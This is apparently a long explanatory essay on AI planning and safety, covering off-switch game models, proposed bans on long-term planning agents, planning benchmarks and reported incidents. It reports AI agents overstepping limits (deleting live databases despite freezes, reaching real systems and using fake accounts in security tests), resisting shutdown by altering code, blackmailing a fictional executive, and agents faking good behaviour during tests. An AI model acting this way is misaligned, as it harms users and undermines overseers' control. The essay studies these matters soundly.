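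The theorem doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that a predictor can become an agent just because somebody labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". For example, if it predicts what a strong chess player would do, anyone can play the moves it predicts. LawZero's answer is to put the power to act in separate code that people can inspect and use the predictor as a check, but it is still researching how to make such agents safe. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding independent verification and operational controls, so that the predictor isn't the only safeguard when, say, an agent proposes installing a software patch.

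### Restricting planners by law

If competition pushes companies towards agents, governments could forbid the most dangerous ones. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, proposed this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They focus on "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to produce plans and favour those they estimate will better serve a given goal over a long period. Governments would bar developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

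They argue for a ban instead of a safety test because, they say, no test would be valid. To find out whether a very capable agent would escape human control, somebody would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might succeed. A fake opportunity works only if the agent can't recognise it. An agent that recognises it has a reason to behave well until people release it. Cohen told the podcast that researchers could publish hundreds of successful tests on weaker agents and still learn nothing from them about the first agent able to recognise a fake opportunity.

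The definition covers any program designed to produce such plans, whether or not it can carry them out. Read literally, it would include a very capable version of Karnofsky's tool if its designers meant it for long-term planning. The coffee robot is far too limited to qualify. The threshold is hard to set because regulators can't directly measure whether a system could escape control. Cohen suggests using approximate measures of capability, and accepts that the law would also stop some harmless systems. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out on their own.

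Cohen has also described an agent that might be safe to build. It works in a sealed room with one person and tries to earn rewards only until the door opens. Anything it does to the outside world comes too late to affect its rewards, so it has no reason to influence that world. But it couldn't deal quickly with customers, markets or other machines, which is much of what companies want agents for.

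### Learning what people want

The second remedy lets the robot act but gives it no fixed objective. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot has to learn this from what the person does.

Suppose the coffee robot gives a 20% probability to the possibility that its colleague cares about the vase. If the colleague cares, breaking it costs 3 points, so the expected cost of crossing the hall is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. That is less than the 1 point the robot loses by taking the longer corridor, so it crosses the hall. Now suppose it sees the colleague take the corridor. The robot's model says that people who care about the vase do this 80% of the time and other people 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the colleague cares rises to

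(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The expected cost of crossing the hall is now 1.5, and the robot takes the corridor.

Before this observation, the unsure robot behaved exactly like a robot with a fixed penalty of 0.6. Uncertainty about a reward changes a robot's behavior only if the robot can learn more about the reward, for example by seeing a person reach for the off switch.

### The off-switch game

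Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this situation as a simple game. A robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +5 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The robot knows these probabilities, and the person knows which case is true. The robot's choices are worth:

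- acting at once: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a well-informed person: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

Waiting is better by 2 points because the person prevents the bad outcome. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a reward for doing so, and it has no reason to switch itself off. Rewards for shutdown, by contrast, had to fall within a narrow range to keep the robot from either interfering with the switch or switching itself off.

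This works because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the person pressed the switch at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the robot would do better to act at once. The planner that blocked its colleague's button likewise treated the press like a power cut, so it learned nothing from it.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

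0.6 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 3 − 5e.

At e = 0.1 that is 2.5, and at e = 0.4 it is 1, the same as acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

The paper uses a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that they let an action worth U go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means poorer judgement. With β = 2, people choose wrongly about 8% of the time when the action is worth 5 or −5, and about 44% when it is worth 0.5 or −0.5.

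### When the robot stops asking

Replace 0.6 with any probability p of at least one half that the action is good. Waiting is then worth 5(p − e) and acting at once is worth 5(2p − 1), so waiting is better only if

e < 1 − p.

The robot defers only while the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. As it learns, p may approach 1. At p = 0.99, it will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. At p = 1, it gains nothing from waiting even if the person never errs, and it loses if the person ever does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates people's preferences with a machine learning model. When people aren't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against models that don't represent their own uncertainty.

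A robot that is certain about what people want may need no correction if it is right, but it behaves the same way if it is wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 5 and a bad one −5, the action has a 60% chance of being good, the robot puts the chance at 95%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that waiting for the person's decision is worth 4.25 and acting is worth 4.5, so it acts. With the correct probability, waiting is worth 2.5 and acting is worth 1. A robot whose model rules out the possibility that anyone cares about vases can never learn that people do, however long it watches them walk around vases.

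*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. It therefore needs a good model of human error as well as of human wishes. The 2025 signalling paper assumes that the person and the robot share the same initial probabilities, which it describes as unlikely in real applications. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot in their game can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

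These results come from small mathematical models. Leading AI systems are usually trained differently, with people's approval treated as a reward to earn. In an assistance game, approval is only evidence about what people want, and the robot has to allow for people approving something by mistake.

### What each remedy costs

An advice-only planner takes up people's time. If a robot runs 200 errands a day and someone spends one minute checking each plan, the checking takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. A predictor could check the plans instead and save most of this time, but a stricter threshold would also block more harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but that assumption would be wrong for a storm warning.

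An unsure planner interrupts people less, but designers can't make it safer just by making it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. It was hard to correct if it had too little uncertainty, and if it had too much, it couldn't tell which action was worth proposing, which reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

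The example from the off-switch game allows a direct comparison. The advice-only planner always waits for the person, while the unsure planner waits only when it expects this to pay. The table gives the true average value of each, leaving out the time people spend checking:

| Situation | Advice only | Unsure planner |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | 3 | 3 |
| The person errs 10% of the time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
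| The person errs 50% of the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| The person errs 10% of the time, and the planner wrongly puts the chance that the action is good at 95% | 2.5 | 1 |

Limiting the planner to advice is safer when it is overconfident, while making it unsure what people want works better when people are poor judges of its plans. Both problems can occur at once when a plan is complicated. If people can only guess whether a plan is good, their approval offers little protection. A planner that accounts for this will act without asking them, even though its action does harm four times out of ten in this example.

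## Do today's AI systems plan as classical planners do?

The planners described so far search through actions that somebody has listed. Most AI systems in use in 2026 are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and usually have no search procedure written into them. The argument about planners applies to a network only if it chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with a goal. Some networks do this, and language models have recently become very good at the kind of problem that planning researchers set for their own programs.

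### Language models on planning problems

Until recently, researchers found that language models couldn't plan reliably. In PlanBench, a widely used set of test problems, models had to stack at most five blocks, and those of 2022 to 2024 often failed. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan but can help other programs plan. In early 2025 the best models still fell well short of classical planners. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two of the problems. The models did badly at bartending, where they had to keep track of which glasses were clean.

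The results changed within about a year. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested language models and classical planners on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but couldn't use any tools. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

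| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But Gemini solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Language models did best in domains where the same few actions repeat many times.

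In the scrambled version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it deprives language models of the hints that names give. Gemini 3.1 Pro still often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure, so it may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. But its score fell by seven problems both in the four domains it recognised and in the four it didn't, which suggests that recognition wasn't the main reason it did so well.

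The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. A language model also isn't guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find a plan when one exists. The test accepted any valid plan, but classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

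### Leaving the search to a solver

Instead of solving a PDDL problem directly, a language model can translate a request into PDDL and let a classical planner do the search. The argument about planners then applies in full, because a classical planner still chooses the actions, even though the language model now writes the domain model.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) has a language model write both the domain model and the specific problem from plain descriptions. The descriptions deliberately leave out the list of facts, so the language model must choose which facts to include. Since many choices could be acceptable, the benchmark tests only whether the resulting plans work in a simulator. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a planner to check that the generated PDDL works.

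Such checks help catch broken models, but a coffee problem that omits the vase would pass them. A language model might be more likely than a hurried engineer to include the vase, since its training text contains a great deal about what can go wrong in offices. A test that scores only whether plans work can't show whether the language model includes it.

### Planning in written reasoning

The best models in Corrêa and colleagues' test planned by writing out their reasoning before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning was long, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). It mixed general problem-solving with tricks for particular domains. When rearranging blocks, for example, the model often began by putting every block on the table.

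Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doesn't think language models plan in the proper sense. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes planning as a search that uses a model of the world, and traces the idea back to the General Problem Solver. He says a pure language model does no search because it simply produces one token after another, but he allows that a system that generates many answers and picks the best is doing a very primitive kind of search. He also said in a lecture at Brown University that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

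The competition results count against the strong version of this claim. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A plan that long fails if a single precondition doesn't hold, so the model must have somehow kept track of what earlier actions had changed. But the prompt listed every action's effects. An office assistant has no list of everything that follows from sending an email, so LeCun's worry applies more strongly to office work.

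If a model plans in writing, people can try to read the plan before the model acts, but it is uncertain how much they would learn. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes conflicting evidence about this. Some studies detect a plan inside the model before it writes anything, so the text might only repeat decisions already made. Other evidence makes it unlikely that a model works out its whole plan in advance.

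Written plans can also direct robots. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a model uses the first camera images to write an ordered list of subgoals, which a separately trained control program then carries out. Later images determine when the robot moves on to the next subgoal, but the model never revises the list. The researchers kept the list fixed so that they could compare control programs fairly, but this left the robot less able to replan than Shakey.

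### Plans inside a network

Some neural networks have learned to plan without writing out a plan. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Like STRIPS planning, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a domain model or a planning algorithm. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would next push a box from each square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers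 made the network wait for five moves before acting, its plans improved.

A probe might detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's plans changed its behavior. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and altered the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the player would never step on. When they made this change in the last layer, the network took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In 200 similar levels that involved pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

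In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same type. Of its 96 internal channels, 59 store the plan. Erasing what these had stored reduced the number of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The connections between channels encode how each move changes a position, so they serve as part of a learned domain model. Where a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and delete its last steps, which lets another route take over. Using this understanding, the researchers strengthened the connections by a factor of 1.4, and the network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

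A network can therefore plan even though no programmer wrote a search procedure, so people can't dismiss the argument about planners by reading the code. They need experiments like these, which are slow and have worked best on small networks trained for one task. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The comparable evidence for language models concerns very short plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word internally and this representation causes it to produce the word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", for instance, a model has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) succeeded consistently. *Where's the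 Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that researchers can detect in a model and information the model acts on. These experiments don't settle whether models can make much longer plans, such as how to keep a colleague away from a button, without writing them out.

### Planning over a learned model of the world

Other researchers keep an explicit search but replace the handwritten domain model with a learned one. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of video, then a second network on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. The second network predicts how a given arm movement will change the scene.

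The user sets the goal with a photograph of the finished task. If z stands for the current camera image, s for the arm's position and z_g for the goal image, the planner looks for the movements a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

P is the predicted scene after T movements, and the bars add up the differences between the prediction and the goal. The search works like this:

1. Generate many sequences of movements at random.
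2. Predict the result of each and measure its distance from the goal.
3. Keep the best sequences, generate new ones similar to them, and repeat this several times.
4. Carry out only the first movement, take a new picture and start again.

Assran and colleagues ran this on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't supplied any of the training data. In three tests, the arm moved its gripper to within 4 cm of the target. It could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, but people did the longer-range part of the planning by supplying two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination.

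This system is a planner in the full sense, and the argument applies to it directly. A goal picture has one advantage over a STRIPS goal, which leaves open everything it doesn't specify. If the picture shows an intact vase, a plan that breaks the vase should end further from the goal, as long as the network detects the difference. A vase outside the picture isn't protected. Goal pictures also share a drawback with counting changed facts, because a chair that somebody has moved counts as a difference too.

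### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun believes this kind of planning can be made safe by design. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants to wire AI systems so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, within strict guardrails, an approach he calls "objective-driven AI". The guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as "Don't run people over" and a ban on swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) contrasted this approach to safety with fine-tuning, the extra training companies use to make language models behave.

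A planner that tests every plan against a rule, as Weld and Etzioni's did, will never return a plan that it predicts will break the rule, whereas fine-tuning can only make bad behaviour less likely. People could also check each plan for catastrophic states before the system acts, as *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggests, provided that researchers learn to read the world model's internal states.

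The same post points out that LeCun doesn't specify what the guardrails would contain, which critics see as the main difficulty. A STRIPS rule about the vase can refer to the fluent "vase intact". *V-JEPA 2* instead represents each image with 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers (about 360,000), none of which a programmer has labelled "person". To enforce "Don't run people over", designers would have to train a detector to recognise the danger from these numbers, and it would sometimes be wrong.

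Search makes those errors more serious. Suppose the detector misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. A single dangerous plan then has a 0.1% chance of getting through. If the planner evaluates 5,000 dangerous plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The planner will choose a missed plan only if it also scores better than the safe ones, but harmful shortcuts often do, as the hall did in the coffee errand.

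Empathy would be even harder, because a detector that learned to recognise happy people from video might respond just as strongly to a film of happy people, and the planner could trigger it by playing one. LeCun's 2022 outline of the design also gave the machine a fixed penalty for running low on power, which is a reason to secure a battery even when the task doesn't need one. He wanted these built-in penalties to be unchangeable so that training couldn't corrupt them, but that would also preserve any mistakes in them. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture to answer objections like these, so at least one defender thinks they can be met.

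Guardrails look most promising for harms that a machine can measure reliably, such as an arm moving too fast. LeCun's proposal names subservience and empathy as things people want but doesn't provide a way to compute them, and specifying goals was difficult for the same reason.

### What a language model brings to the goal

A language model receives its goal in ordinary words. If a colleague asks for coffee, nobody writes down that the vase should survive, but the model can guess this from what it has learned about people and vases. In a normal description, a model can recognise that crossing the hall deletes "vase intact" and might choose the corridor. If that fact has a random name, as in the scrambled descriptions, the model has no more basis for protecting it than a STRIPS planner does. Corrêa and colleagues scored only whether plans were valid, so their results don't show how often a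 model would use its knowledge this way. The office assistants described earlier usually kept to what the user had authorised, but not always, so common sense seems to protect people only some of the time.

The general argument assumed that only the problem description guides a planner's choices, but a language model's choices also depend on tendencies from its training. These may lead it to avoid breaking a vase that nobody mentioned. They may also include lasting goals that nobody asked for, which are hard to find because no known part of the model lists what it will pursue from one task to the next. The coffee planner's goal, by contrast, is written as G in a problem file that anyone can open, read and change.

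Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to these agents. Behaviour can mislead, because a model may lack the ability to achieve a goal it has, and a model with other goals might behave well because doing so helps it reach them.

Researchers studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Fetching the key is an instrumental subgoal that any planner would adopt here. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally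 short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

A classical planner looking for the shortest plan would never detour for a key it didn't need. The model's choices seem to depend partly on what keys are usually for. That makes it less predictable than a planner and means people can't assume a model will acquire only what its task requires. Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode a rough map of the grid and the next few moves from the model's internal activity. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probes recovered less information about the map and longer plans, but more about the next move.

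### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a model pursues a goal that people give it. In Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, goal-directedness means how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal. The score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

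One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, though each measurement was slightly off. Two blocks chosen at random give a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model would average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it could, but actually averages 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. The researchers estimated how carefully each model could measure by giving it a task that involved only measuring.

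Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a consistent property of each model.

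The study tested models from 2025 or earlier and left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the simulator's replies, so its scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. A low score is also not necessarily a fault. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require an agent to hold back, for example by making money without committing fraud. Very strong goal-directedness would lead a system to use unsafe means.

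The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, and wouldn't reveal a goal the model had acquired in training. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming the goal beforehand. They ask whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many simple reward functions that reward only a few states. So far they have tested this mainly in toy environments.

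### Which of the old protections remain

Six conditions helped to keep Shakey and the Remote Agent from doing harm, and several no longer hold for today's systems. People used to write the goal and the domain model together, but now the user types the goal, and the model comes from training or from another AI system. Today's models can also represent far more harms. A language model can describe people, passwords and off switches, although the robot arm's model, which learned from clips a few seconds long, is still nearly as narrow as Shakey's. Slow search no longer prevents long plans, although language models need a lot of computing power to make them.

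How many actions a system can take now depends mostly on what people connect it to. *V-JEPA 2* could move an arm about 13 cm at a time, and a language model without tools can only produce text. Like Shakey's laboratory, the PDDL problems, Sokoban levels and grids used as tests in this section contain nobody who wants the plan to fail. An assistant that handles email or negotiates with other programs deals with people or programs that might want its plan to fail.

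The last condition, that people or other software can stop a bad plan, holds wherever somebody maintains that ability. This is easiest when the plan is written down, as in Corrêa and colleagues' test, where a program rejected every invalid plan before counting the results. But that program checks only whether a plan is valid, so it would approve Plan A.

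## What have today's planning systems done when given real powers?

In 2025 and 2026, people gave language model agents access to live databases, servers and the open internet, and some of these agents did serious damage. A case would match the argument about planners most closely if the system predicted a serious harm nobody asked for and caused it anyway because that helped with its task. Most known cases match only in part. The agent may have misread its situation, researchers may have staged the scenario, or what the agent predicted may be unknown.

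### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent evidently still had the power to make changes, so the freeze depended on the agent following it.

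A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it, posting as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent sent the company's hosting provider a single command that deleted the live database and all the backups of its storage volume in nine seconds. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them.

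The outage lasted 30 hours. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone, but Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the company recovered its data two days later.

The PocketOS incident closely resembles Weld and Etzioni's 1994 example of a software agent that deletes documents to free disk space. Their planner checked each action against the user's constraints, but at PocketOS the rule was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and nothing checked the command against it. Even a strict check would have missed the loss of the backups if the domain model didn't include that effect.

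When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had deleted the volume to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials, and that it should have asked first or found a safer solution. If that is accurate, the deletion was a harmful means to an ordinary goal, as we would expect from the argument. But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards from the record of the conversation, so the explanation may not describe what produced the command. The agent also called deleting a volume the most destructive action possible. It could therefore recognise the harm when asked, but it may not have predicted it beforehand.

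In other deletions, the agent seems instead to have misunderstood its surroundings. According to a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test database. Backups restored only some of the data. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), which seems to describe the same case, reports that the developer had given the agent broad access and told it to run whatever commands it needed to fix problems in a personal web project, and that every table was empty ten minutes later.

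TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to mishandled junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that treats such a link as an ordinary folder can delete files elsewhere as a side effect.

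People often dispute who is to blame when an AI agent is said to have caused damage. The Swedish edition of the show *The Challenge* lost its finished season in October 2026, weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites reports that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Both accounts can be true, since people decided what the agent could do and were responsible for the backups.

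These incidents support the part of the argument about operational powers. The agents had access to far more than their tasks required, and they acted too fast for anyone to step in. None of the reports describes an agent trying to gain power or avoid correction. The reports also can't show how often agents do this kind of damage, because nobody reports the tasks that went well.

### Security tests that reached real people

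Developers use exercises on simulated networks to test how well a model can break into computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public versions.

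Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so four in 481 million isn't a useful estimate of how often a connected agent attacks strangers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw such behaviour far more often when it tested Claude Mythos 5, again without the model's usual safeguards. Testers deliberately left internet access on while the model tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's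 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also made edits under an administrator's name. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes this case but objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. The agents' behaviour can be described without that word as pursuing an instrumental subgoal, because communicating made their tasks easier and the wiki let them do it.

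People disagree about how to interpret such incidents. In a letter to the US Congress, Anthropic said the incidents involving Claude were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this position, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. The distinction matters for Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking. It matters much less for Wiener's, which requires only an assigned goal, because a model that mistakes a real computer for a simulated one has no reason to avoid damaging it.

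The AISI case is the real event that best matches the argument so far. The model had a legitimate task, and its testers hadn't asked it to deceive anyone. But the task was to attack computers, and the model's safeguards were off. An office assistant with its safeguards on might behave very differently.

### Shutdown tests

The coffee robot blocked its off button because its planner needed power to finish the errand. In 2025 experiments, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models do something similar. Each model had a simple task to finish on a computer that was going to shut down, and it could interfere with the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how language models write about their own ending, reports that Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered in some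 trials. The highest rate of interference was 97%, in trials where the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research then moved the test to a robot dog that had to patrol a room. A language model controlled the dog, seeing through its camera and sending movement commands. Pressing a red "DOG SHUTDOWN" button in the room would turn the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

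Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot resisted less often. It resisted in 3 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

The dog's situation resembles the button example because a patrol has no natural end, so shutdown always interrupts it, and because the researchers had left the model an action that could prevent the shutdown. But a classical planner that searches in a fixed order returns the same plan every time it gets the same problem. The language model was less consistent, resisting in about half of the simulated trials. It may partly have been imitating what people have written about machines and off switches, and the trials can't separate that from planning.

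The main criticism is that the models received conflicting instructions. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the original results to this ambiguity, not to self-preservation. If people ask a model to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, it is unclear which request matters more. The researchers found that resistance stopped when they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

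Palisade's larger experiment partly answers this, since one model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates also depended on how clearly and strongly Palisade worded the instruction. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally place standing rules, than when it was part of the user's request.

The ambiguity explanation makes it less likely that these models value their own survival. It gives less reassurance that the off switch will work, because people often give unclear instructions and most need the switch when they have given a bad one.

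### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios where harming someone would help them reach a goal. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for a fictional company and was told to pursue a goal such as strengthening American industry. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It could send emails without approval, and nobody had told it to protect itself or threaten anyone.

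The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. No model resorted to blackmail in control runs where it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over its goal.

Other scenarios tested whether models would leak company secrets or take an action that could lead to a person's death. Models from every major provider did some of these things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion. The models wrote out reasons for their actions, but written reasoning may not show how a model reached its decision. Anthropic added that at the time it knew of no such case outside experiments.

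The researchers also tried adding direct instructions, such as not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage. In one comparison, this lowered the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Many critics found the scene contrived. The affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a short set of emails, which made them easy for the model to connect. The researchers acknowledged that this might have made blackmail unusually prominent. They had also deliberately removed most of the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal. The coffee robot's button problem had the same weakness. Such a test shows that a system can choose a harmful plan when nearly all the alternatives fail, but not how often it would do so in a real office, where it could usually argue its case or leave the task unfinished.

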